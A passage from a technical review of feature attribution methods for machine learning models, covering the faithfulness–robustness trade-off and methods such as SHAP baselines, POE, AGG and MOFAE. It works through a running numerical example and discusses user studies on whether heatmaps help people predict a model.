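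Dividing by the distance also works with a baseline that all inputs share. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast version of SHAP for neural networks, divides each score by the distance between the feature and its average, passes the results backwards through the network, and multiplies by the distance at the end. Leaving out that last multiplication gives average slopes instead of contributions. The table compares the two kinds of baseline for the running example. Where the input equals the baseline, the division is 0/0, so the table uses the gradient, which is the limit as the baseline approaches the input.

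| Baseline | Scores | F | R | Lowest possible F at that R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below each input | 1, 7, 19 | 93 | 1008 | 17.5 |
| 2 below each input | 1, 4, 13 | 264 | 468 | 69.1 |
| 0 for all inputs | 1, 4, 9 | 392 | 196 | 130.7 |
| 1 for all inputs | 3, 7, 13 | 221 | 304 | 100.6 |
| 2 for all inputs | 7, 12, 19 | 80 | 436 | 74.3 |
| 3 for all inputs | 13, 19, 27 | 149 | 592 | 52.0 |

Moving the shared baseline from 0 to 2, the average input, makes the scores more faithful but less robust, and brings them close to the frontier. Moving it to 3 increases both losses. A shared baseline helps for the same reason that a shared set of samples helped LIME. Every explanation averages over a path to the same baseline, which makes the scores more similar to one another.

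With a small h, the explanation describes how the model behaves close to the loan applicant. This also means that a premise of the impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues no longer holds, namely that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. With a shared baseline, the explanation covers the model's behaviour all the way from the applicant to the average customer. A feature's score then becomes unstable when its value is almost average, at least if features interact or the model has jumps.

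Both versions, like WeightedSHAP, also give up local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem implies that, once the background and the filling are fixed, any further setting that changes the exact scores must break local accuracy or at least one of the theorem's other two properties.

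## Can the balance be set directly?

The noise width in SmoothGrad, the kernel width in LIME and the background in SHAP change faithfulness and robustness only indirectly. Tadesse and colleagues propose POE (property-optimised explanations), which lets the user decide directly how much each property matters. A solver then finds the scores that best satisfy those priorities.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, optimised attributions for chosen properties, one function at a time. One of its strategies for robustness was to sample constant attributions at random and keep the one with the lowest loss. POE replaces this kind of sampling with an exact calculation.

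### Solving for the scores

POE treats the scores as unknowns and minimises

λ_F · F + λ_R · R

The weights λ_F and λ_R are its hyperparameters. The user can add other properties, such as smoothness or low complexity, each with its own weight.

If the user knows all the inputs in advance, this is a quadratic program, meaning that the unknowns appear only in squares and products of two. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one linear equation per input:

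λ_F (wₙ − gₙ) + 2λ_R · Σₘ Sₙₘ (wₙ − wₘ) = 0

The first term keeps the score close to the gradient, and the second keeps it close to the scores of similar inputs. With equal similarity weights, the solution is the frontier formula from earlier, with

a = λ_F / (λ_F + 2N·λ_R)

In the running example, λ_F = 6/7 and λ_R = 1/7 give a = 1/2 and the halfway scores 8.5, 13 and 20.5.

The same equations also work for local similarity weights, where the frontier formula fails. If only the neighbouring pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) count, with λ_F = 1 and λ_R = 1/2, the solution is 8.25, 13.5 and 20.25. The original gradients 3, 12 and 27 are the sum of their mean of 14, a steady rise of −12, 0 and 12, and a bend of 1, −2 and 1. POE halves the rise and reduces the bend to a quarter of its size.

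The weights are harder to interpret than they look, because F has N terms and R has N², so their effect depends on the number of inputs. In the running example, equal weights of 0.5 give a = 1/7, and the attribution is already close to the constant 14. On a grid of a million inputs, the halfway attribution needs a λ_R of about 0.0000005, and almost the whole range of λ_R from 0 to 1 gives nearly constant scores. Dividing F by N and R by N² removes this dependence, so equal weights give a = 1/3 for any number of inputs.

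### Why the weights reach the whole frontier

As long as both weights are positive, the attribution that minimises the weighted sum lies on the frontier, because any attribution that dominated it would have a lower sum.

For the weights to reach every point on the frontier, the losses also have to be convex. A loss is convex if averaging two attributions never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. F is convex, and so is R when no similarity weight is negative. If we draw a straight line between any two attributions' dots on the plot, then for every point on that line, some average of the two attributions does at least as well on both losses. The frontier therefore curves towards the ideal corner and has no dents. At each point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches it without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives the weights for that point.

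At the robust end, where λ_F = 0, all constant attributions tie, even though the constant 14 dominates the constant 3. A tiny positive λ_F breaks the tie in favour of 14.

Without convexity, weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a user chooses among three finished attributions with losses (F, R) of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), none of which dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the middle attribution always has a weighted sum of 6, while one of the others has a sum of 5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the middle one.

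The user could instead set a limit on one loss and minimise the other. *Extremal Contours* (2025) does something similar for images: the user chooses what fraction of the image the explanation should cover, and the method searches for the most faithful region of about that size. Varying the fraction gives a curve of area against faithfulness. A limit may also be easier to understand than a weight. For example, limiting R to at most a quarter of its value for the raw gradient gives the halfway attribution for any number of inputs.

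### Other definitions of the two properties

POE also accepts a robustness loss based on the largest difference:

Σₙ maxₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖²

A maximum has no derivative where two differences tie, so Tadesse and colleagues introduce an upper limit Δₙ for each input. The solver minimises the sum of these limits while keeping every squared difference from input n at or below Δₙ. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so varying the weights can still produce every point on the frontier.

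This change hardly matters in the running example. The scores 11, 14 and 17 are on the new frontier, with F = 168 and a largest-difference loss of 81. The point on the old frontier with the same F has scores of about 11.3, 13.5 and 17.2 and a largest-difference loss of 82. The printed formula, like R with equal weights, compares every input with every other, so it is not the local max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues.

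Replacing gradient matching with function matching changes much more. The faithful end of the frontier becomes 1, 4 and 9, and the robust end moves from the constant 14 to the constant 7. A constant score of 7 predicts outputs of 7, 14 and 21, but the true outputs are 1, 8 and 27, so each prediction is off by 6. The loss multiplies the error in each score by the input, so errors at large inputs matter more, and the constant is 7 rather than the mean of 1, 4 and 9.

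Function matching can remove the trade-off when there are at least as many features as inputs and the inputs are linearly independent. The same attribution can then match the output exactly at every input. Ten photographs with tens of thousands of pixels each would normally meet these conditions. One heatmap shared by all ten would have no loss of either kind, but it would be useless for understanding any particular photograph.

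Function matching can also be a strict requirement instead of a weighted loss. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* tested several methods against this requirement on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each. LIME violated it in all 160 cases, and its average gap between w · x and f(x) ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across the datasets.

For complexity, POE uses the sum of the absolute scores, which is also convex. When F is the only other term, this penalty moves every score towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. With λ_F = 1 and a complexity weight of 8, the gradients 3, 12 and 27 become 0, 8 and 23. The absolute scores have the units of the gradient, while F has those units squared, so the same weights give a different balance if a model's output changes from euros to cents.

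### Explaining inputs that arrive later

A bank can't list all its inputs in advance, because loan applications arrive one at a time. But R compares each explanation with others, so POE needs a rule for the whole input space. Tadesse and colleagues get one from Gaussian process regression, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements.

The unknown function here is E(x), the attribution at input x. The method starts from a prior, an assumption about which functions are plausible before any data arrive. A kernel k(x, x′) expresses how strongly the scores at two inputs should resemble each other. The method then treats the model's gradients at a set of sample inputs, called *inducing points*, as noisy measurements of E, and computes the most probable function given those measurements. That function minimises

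(1/ς²) · Σₙ ‖E(xₙ) − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + Eᵀ Σ⁻¹ E

where ς² is the variance of the measurement noise. In the second term, E is the list of all the scores and Σ is their covariance under the prior. The first term is F with a weight.

The second term becomes a robustness loss if the prior is flat over the overall level of the scores. Tadesse and colleagues arrange this by giving the scores an unknown common mean and letting its variance σ² go to infinity. Only differences between scores then affect the penalty, and the similarity weight for each pair is the negative of the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance. They state in Proposition 1 that if the inducing points are uniformly distributed and ς² = 1/N, the estimate approaches the best attribution function as N and σ² go to infinity.

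The noise level in the printed proposition appears to be wrong. Consider a single score with a prior mean of m and a prior variance of 1. After N measurements of the gradient g with noise variance v, the estimate is

m + N/(N + v) · (g − m)

With v = 1/N, the estimate tends to g as N grows. A full Gaussian process with an ordinary smooth kernel does the same, so the attribution would converge to the raw gradient whatever balance the user chose. The balance stays fixed only if the noise variance grows in proportion to N. With v = N, for example, the estimate always lies halfway between m and g.

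The similarity weights can also be negative. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and inputs 1, 2 and 3, each neighbouring pair has a weight of 1.52, but the pair (1, 3) has a weight of −0.67. The loss therefore rewards a difference between the explanations at 1 and 3, although the total over all pairs never becomes negative in this example.

With this kernel and a noise variance of 1, the running example gets scores of 8.6, 13.6 and 19.8. The same fit gives a score of 17.4 at the new input 2.5, where the gradient is 18.75. At x = 10, far from all the inducing points, it gives 14.3, while the gradient is 300. The method has no information about the model in that region, so it falls back on the average score.

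The placement of the inducing points therefore matters. In a test with one feature, Tadesse and colleagues compared 100 points spread over the whole range from −10 to 10 with 100 points placed around each input in turn. The nearby points gave smaller errors as long as they covered a neighbourhood at least about as wide as the kernel. But they require a new fit for every input, whereas the spread-out points need only one fit for all inputs. Tadesse and colleagues recommend nearby points when the inputs are sparse, as they are in high dimensions.

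They also explained 1000 ImageNet photographs using up to 1000 other photographs as inducing points. As the number of inducing points grew, the total loss approached that of a solver given all the photographs in advance. This supports the Gaussian process as an approximation to the quadratic program, but doesn't test whether the explanations are useful.

### Averaging existing attributions

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that Tadesse and colleagues call AGG. It takes a weighted average of base attributions, which other methods have already produced, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. AGG chooses the weights to minimise average sensitivity (the average squared change in the attribution under small random perturbations of the input), infidelity, or their sum. Each minimisation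 is a quadratic program with only one unknown per base attribution.

Averaging helps when the base attributions err in different directions. Suppose the gradient is 12 and two methods give scores of 10 and 16. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10, but the average score of 13 has a squared error of only 1. The difference of 9 is the average squared distance of the two scores from their mean. Decker and colleagues prove this relation in general:

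loss of the average = average of the losses − spread of the base attributions

The spread is never negative, so an average is at least as good as the methods it combines are on average, though it may be worse than the best of them. With optimised weights, it is no worse than the best method on the perturbations used to choose the weights, since AGG can always give that method all the weight.

Decker and colleagues also bound how far the chosen weights can fall short on new perturbations. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of perturbations used for the optimisation. With the 50 perturbations they used, seven base methods and 95 percent confidence, the bound is almost four times the largest squared error that any base method can make, so it guarantees nothing. The bound becomes informative only with more than 770 perturbations.

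The evidence for AGG is therefore experimental. Decker and colleagues tested the weights on 200 fresh perturbations of each of 500 ImageNet images. AGG had the lowest average sensitivity on all five networks in one experiment and the lowest infidelity on all five in another. The next table shows results for ResNet-18 on two measures that they did not optimise directly. One is infidelity with pixels replaced by zeros instead of blurred, and the other is relative input stability, which compares the change in the attribution with the change in the input. Lower is better for both.

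| Attribution | Infidelity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 7.69 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.21 | 3.61 |
| Plain average of seven methods | 3.16 | 5.33 |
| AGG, optimised for faithfulness | 2.82 | 5.73 |
| AGG, optimised for both | 2.83 | 3.62 |
| AGG, optimised for robustness | 2.97 | 3.27 |

Compared with optimising for faithfulness alone, optimising for both properties greatly improved stability and reduced faithfulness by almost nothing. We would expect this near the end of a curved frontier. The plain average did worse than the best single method on each measure.

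The robustness results probably leave out changes in the weights. AGG chooses new weights for each input, and for most methods they ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images. Decker and colleagues hold the weights fixed while they perturb the image during optimisation. They most likely did the same in the evaluation, because choosing new weights for every perturbed image would have taken more than an hour per image on one of the networks. If two similar loan applicants get different weights, their explanations could differ more than the reported sensitivity suggests.

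AGG can also reduce the need to choose hyperparameters. Decker and colleagues used it to combine six versions of LIME, one for each pairing of two patch layouts with three penalty strengths. For images with a small main object, AGG gave more weight to the versions with a strong penalty, which produce scores for only a few patches. Most of the gain from adding base methods came from the first three.

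*MESD* (2026) also uses a weighted average, combining explainers such as SHAP and LIME with weights that the user can set or optimise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyses averages over separately trained models when features are correlated. With one model, the attribution is faithful to that model but the feature ranking is unstable. As the number of models grows, the ranking becomes stable, but features that carry the same information end up tied. The number of models is therefore a hyperparameter that controls a similar trade-off, although stability here means agreement between repeated evaluations, not between inputs.

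### Searching for many balances at once

*Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MOFAE, which uses evolutionary search to find a collection of explanations with different balances of faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity. Users don't have to set weights in advance.

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, combines and randomly alters them, and favours those that no other candidate dominates. A popular version, NSGA-II, also favours candidates in sparse parts of the frontier. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), evolutionary search needs no derivatives and can handle non-convex losses. It could therefore find the middle attribution that no weighted sum selects. Its main drawback, according to the paper,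 is that it isn't guaranteed to find the frontier.

Wang and colleagues compared MOFAE with six existing methods on eight datasets. They report that MOFAE achieved higher faithfulness, lower sensitivity and lower complexity, and produced a more diverse set of explanations. They present this diversity as a way to serve people with different needs.

Tadesse and colleagues object that MOFAE gives the user no control over how its explanations balance faithfulness and robustness. The user can't control this during the search, but can still choose among the resulting explanations. If none of them has the balance the user wants, no setting will produce one that does.

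### How the three methods compared

Tadesse and colleagues ran all three methods on their eight test functions. They gave AGG six base attributions, three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME, and changed it to minimise the same weighted sum as POE. MOFAE started from the same six attributions plus 100 more from SmoothGrad.

For most functions, POE was the only method that covered the whole frontier. AGG missed it for the sum of cubes. MOFAE found no explanations with a low R for the sum of cubes or the sum of exponentials, and some of its explanations for the cubic with interactions were not optimal. With complexity as a third objective, MOFAE still covered the balance between faithfulness and robustness for the sum of sin(e^(x/10)), but it missed many solutions with low complexity.

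The starting attributions can explain much of this. SmoothGrad does not lower R for either of these sums at any noise width, so MOFAE began with more than a hundred attributions that had no advantage in robustness. It then had to search through three million scores, three for each of a million inputs.

AGG has a similar problem in the running example. If its base attributions all come from SmoothGrad, every weighted average of them is the gradient plus a constant, so R stays at 1764. AGG then gives all the weight to the one with the narrowest noise, whatever balance the user requests. A lower R becomes possible if the base attributions also include the scores 1, 4 and 9, which LIME without an intercept gives for narrow noise. Mixing these equally with the raw gradient gives 2, 8 and 18, with F = 98 and R = 784, but the frontier has an F of about 33 at that R.

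With equal similarity weights, every point on the frontier is an average of the raw gradient and the constant mean gradient. If Tadesse and colleagues had included these two as base attributions, AGG could have reached the frontier and matched POE exactly on all eight functions. The comparison is fair evidence that AGG depends on its base attributions, but not that averaging is inherently inferior.

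The remaining experiments are smaller. For polynomials and periodic functions with ten features, Tadesse and colleagues used 100 random inputs. They also trained neural networks with one hidden layer on a solar flare dataset. POE again gave the best balances, while AGG and MOFAE depended heavily on their base attributions. They also explained a ResNet image classifier with about 25.6 million parameters on ten ImageNet photographs. POE covered the frontier, while the other methods' explanations were suboptimal and clustered in one corner of the plot.

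For inputs with few features, they report these running times per setting:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| POE | about 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.13 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 |
| AGG | 33.01 |
| MOFAE | 40.51 |

POE's time is plausible because, with equal similarity weights, the solution requires little more than averaging the gradients. AGG's 33 seconds is harder to explain. At the listed speeds, its six base attributions should take less than 2 seconds, and choosing six weights is a very small quadratic program. Most of the time is therefore probably due to the implementation rather than the method.

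### Is winning on these losses enough?

POE minimises the same losses that the plots measure. If the losses are convex and the solver works, no other method can do better on them, so POE is on the frontier by construction. The plots still show how far the other methods are from the frontier. Finding out whether POE gives better explanations requires measures that it has not optimised or tests with users.

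One such measure in the paper is whether two attributions agree on the most important feature. For a cubic function, POE's explanations at settings of 0.1 and 0.9 had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is full agreement. The score should have been higher under the conditions of the main comparison. On a symmetric grid with equal similarity weights, each feature of a sum of cubes has the same mean gradient, so moving along the frontier never changes the order of the features. The same is true of the cubic with interactions. Either this comparison used other inputs or weights, or the solutions were not exact. AGG's explanations at 0.5 and 0.9 agreed completely, which is consistent with AGG having no better average to move to.

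The main comparison used equal similarity weights, so it also doesn't show how well POE works with local weights. POE supports them, but they make the calculation much harder. A million inputs have 10¹² ordered pairs, so a solver couldn't simply store all the similarity weights.

The ten photographs provide little evidence about images in general. If all pairs count equally, a good value of R requires similar heatmaps even for unrelated pictures, perhaps a fish and a lorry, whose objects are in different places. SmoothGrad and LIME were never meant to provide that. If unrelated pictures get weights close to zero, hardly any pairs contribute to R.

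Direct optimisation can also exploit weaknesses in a measure. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studied attributions optimised for insertion, a test that adds an image's features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's output recovers. An unconstrained optimiser achieved the highest insertion scores in the study but did poorly on deletion, which removes the features in the same order. When it started from an all-black image, it also made convolutional networks predict the requested class for 92.8 to 100 percent of the targets. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created patterns that drive the model's output.

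POE with gradient matching avoids this weakness because it compares scores with the gradient and never feeds an optimised image to the model. It still inherits any weakness in F and R.

### Faster solvers and later work

Tadesse and colleagues call scalability a limitation of POE and say the method slows down when it has to solve a quadratic program. They suggest *amortisation*, which means doing most of the computation once so that each new explanation requires little computation.

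*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses this approach for insertion and deletion. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce attributions for a fixed model. For each training image, it picks a random number k, keeps the k features with the highest scores, masks the rest, and compares the model's output with the original. Selecting the top k features has no useful derivative, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the selection. After training, the second network explains a new image in a single pass.

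Møller and colleagues report that the attributions were also robust, even though the training loss contained no robustness term. However, Ra-NEM doesn't let the user choose a balance. Its loss also depends only on the ranking of the features, which wouldn't change if every score doubled, so a low loss doesn't imply a low F. Møller and colleagues note that their loss can be combined with others, so a user could add a weighted robustness loss. Changing the balance later would then require retraining the network, unless the network also took the loss weights as an input.

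*EVO-LRP* (2025) applies evolutionary search to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards through its layers to obtain attribution scores. Its measures include faithfulness and average sensitivity, and some runs optimise two objectives at once. Because the search keeps the method's structure, it sets far fewer numbers than a search that treats every score as an unknown.

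As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the comparison by Tadesse and colleagues or tested POE on a language model. *o-MEGA* (2025) comes closer to language applications by automatically searching for the best explanation method on a semantic matching task. Most methods scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, but their plausibility scores, which measure how easily people could understand the explanations, ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. The search chose occlusion, which had the highest average of the two scores. POE has no loss for plausibility, and adding one would require data on which explanations people find understandable.

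## Which balance does a given task need?

F and R alone can't determine which attribution on the frontier to choose, so the choice depends on how someone will use the explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant's list must include only features that would change the decision if the applicant acted on them. The scientist can discard irrelevant features, but would never learn about a relevant one that the explanation left out. If researchers knew which properties each task needs, they could rule out many explanations by computer before testing the rest on people.

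### Simulated users, then real ones

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues tried this in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They made four types of attribution: faithful, robust, sparse (few non-zero scores), and both sparse and robust. They defined faithfulness as a form of function matching, tested at and around each input. The robust attributions were constant.

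Their simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels, which learned each task from ten solved examples that included the explanations. The type of explanation made a difference in ten of the 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user they ran. They then tested four of those ten on people.

They recruited 287 participants online and kept the 156 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant saw one type of explanation, studied ten examples and answered 30 questions. The questions were about medical care for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

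| Task | Best in simulation | All participants | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model use a forbidden feature? | Faithful | Faithful beat every other type | Same |
| Will the output rise or fall if one feature changes? | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not faithful | Robust beat sparse and faithful |
| What will the output be? | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Faithful beat only sparse-and-robust | Faithful beat both robust types |
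| The same, under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

Tadesse and colleagues cite this work for the claims that audits need faithful explanations, even complex ones, and that "what if" reasoning needs robust explanations more than faithful ones. The results support the claim about audits, since faithful explanations beat each of the other types (p < 0.01). Constant explanations did worse because they give the forbidden feature the same score every time, while the right answer varied from case to case. The sparse explanations kept only the two largest of ten scores, which could hide a small but real influence.

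The evidence for the "what if" claim is weaker, because robust explanations beat faithful ones only in the top half of each group. Nofshin and colleagues looked at the top half because participants seemed to divide into those who had worked out how to use the explanation and those who had not. But the groups had a median of ten people, which leaves about five in each top half. Selecting people by their results also makes each group look more uniform than it is, which exaggerates the significance of any difference.

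Participants' written strategies show that some of those given robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the model's trends from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore.

### How large is the change?

The model in the "what if" task also suited robust explanations. Each feature x added 5 sin(20x) + wx to the output, a fast wave on top of a steady trend. With w = 20, the slope ranges from −80 to 120 and is negative at about 44 percent of inputs, although the trend always rises. The faithful explanations followed the wave, while the robust ones gave each feature's trend weight, w.

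One sample question changes a feature by 15. If that figure is in the model's own units, the trend changes the output by 300 and the wave changes it by at most 10. The sign of w then always gives the right answer, while the local slope often gives the wrong one. If we measured infidelity with changes of this size, the robust explanation would be more faithful. The result is therefore stronger evidence for matching an explanation to the size of the change in question than for the claim that people benefit from stability itself.

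The experiment also didn't test a compromise between the faithful and the constant scores, so the results don't show whether people would do better with one. The results don't show how often the balance matters in practice either, since Nofshin and colleagues chose models with strong trade-offs and picked some of the questions because the simulated users had needed the right explanation to answer them.

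### Do heatmaps help people predict a model?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested existing attribution methods on images. They recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the model's output.

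The three scenarios involved a network that told huskies from wolves using the background, one that classified leaves from two plant families, and one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the images without heatmaps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
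|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer) | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Comparing the raw gradient with SmoothGrad comes closest to testing the balance, although Colin and colleagues used only one noise width. SmoothGrad looked more useful than the raw gradient in the husky task but no better in the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the raw gradient breaks a large region, such as a snowy background, into speckles that are hard to interpret. The leaf model relied on fine details such as veins, so smoothing had less to improve. This explanation is plausible, but each group had only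 about 30 people, and the reported tests compare each method with no heatmap, not with the other methods.

Colin and colleagues also scored the heatmaps on three measures of faithfulness based on altering pixels. None of the measures predicted which heatmaps would help people. For the most common one, deletion, the relationship was weak and possibly negative. Six methods per scenario are too few to conclude that faithfulness does harm, but the result is a good reason not to treat a better deletion score as a sign of a more useful explanation. Colin and colleagues did not measure robustness, so their experiment cannot show whether robustness accounts for SmoothGrad's result.

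Tadesse and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that detecting a model's biases requires smoothness more than faithfulness. Colin and colleagues did not measure smoothness either, but they estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as an image file. For the huskies, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't test it. Elsewhere, Tadesse and colleagues cite Nofshin and colleagues for the view that detecting bias requires a more faithful and less compact explanation. The two statements are compatible if "bias" means reliance on a whole background in the first and on a single forbidden feature in the second.

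No heatmap helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that a heatmap shows which regions the model uses but not what it detects in them, which is little use when the two animals have similar ears and snouts. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found high similarity for every method on the foxes. However, integrated gradients had slightly higher similarity on the leaves (0.411, against at most 0.41 for the foxes) and still helped people there, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. If heatmaps do lack the information people need, changing the balance between faithfulness and robustness won't add it.

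### Can software choose from stated priorities?

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, a program that recommends an explanation method and its hyperparameters. Users say what they want explained and give each property of the explanation a weight. The program tries different settings for each suitable method, rescales the results so that the properties are comparable, and ranks the settings by their weighted scores.

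In the paper's main example, a physician wants to understand a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. The weights are 2 for low infidelity, 1 for robustness and 0.5 for using few features. LIME with one feature scored highest, at 1.023, ahead of LIME with three features (1.019) and five features (0.963). The best SHAP setting scored −0.287.

The ranking of the LIME settings depends heavily on the weights. Calculations from the published component scores show that lowering the weight on using few features from 0.5 to 0.48 would rank three features above one, and lowering it below about 0.22 would rank five features first. Few physicians could justify choosing 0.5 over 0.48. Cugny and colleagues sensibly advise users to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing.

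AutoXAI varied only the number of features, the number of samples and SHAP's regularisation. It did not vary LIME's kernel width, the setting that moved LIME along the frontier in the running example. The physician's weights for faithfulness and robustness therefore mostly affected the choice between LIME and SHAP.

Even that choice is questionable. Cugny and colleagues suggest that SHAP did badly on the diabetes data because the model made little use of interactions between features. A simpler explanation is that their infidelity measure treats SHAP's contributions as rates of change.

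Tadesse and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind have the same limitations as the methods they tune. For x³, SmoothGrad's noise width has no effect on R, so a program that could tune only SmoothGrad would recommend zero noise no matter how much weight the user gave to robustness. POE avoids this problem, but the user still has to know which weights to choose.

### An auditor and a planner

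In the running example, two people could reasonably choose opposite ends of the same frontier. The scores are 14 + a(g − 14), where g is the gradient (3, 12 or 27) and a ranges from 0, which makes every score the mean gradient of 14, to 1, which leaves the raw gradient unchanged. The calculations below are original to this report.

Suppose a regulator forbids the model's output from changing by more than 25 per unit of the feature. The model breaks this rule at input 3, where the gradient is 27. The score there is 14 + 13a, which exceeds 25 only if a is above about 0.85. Detecting a smaller breach would require a larger a, and the auditor doesn't know the size of a breach in advance, so the safe choice is a = 1.

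With this choice, the auditor gives up all the robustness the frontier offers. The score jumps from 12 to 27 between inputs 2 and 3, so the auditor has to check every case separately. A score of zero would not prove that the model ignores the feature either, since the gradient of x³ is also zero at input 0.

The planner is at one of the three inputs and wants to know what would happen at another. The next table shows the score at the starting point multiplied by the size of the move.

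| Move | True change in output | Predicted with a = 1 | Predicted with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +7 | +3 | +12.9 |
| 1 to 3 | +26 | +6 | +25.8 |
| 2 to 1 | −7 | −12 | −13.8 |
| 2 to 3 | +19 | +12 | +13.8 |
| 3 to 2 | −19 | −27 | −15.3 |
| 3 to 1 | −26 | −54 | −30.6 |

The squared errors add up to 1338 with the raw gradient but 143 with a = 0.1, which is almost the best value of a for these six moves. R falls to about 18, while F rises to 238. The planner's scores are more accurate for large moves but less accurate for small ones. For example, raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 increases the output by 0.33, but the planner's score predicts an increase of 1.29. The planner's scores would also be useless to the auditor, because the score at input 3 is 15.3, well within the limit of 25.

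The best balance for "what if" questions depends on which moves the planner considers, and it is not always at the robust end. If the planner considers only moves between neighbouring inputs, the best a is about 0.49, close to the halfway attribution. If one-unit moves can also leave the range, from 1 to 0 or from 3 to 4, the best a is 1. Averaging over other inputs helps the planner only when the move leads towards those inputs.

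A bank could give the auditor and the planner different explanations, since both come from the same gradients. A planner who can run the model needs neither explanation and can compare the model's outputs instead. A rejected applicant usually can't run the model, so has to rely on whichever balance the bank has chosen.
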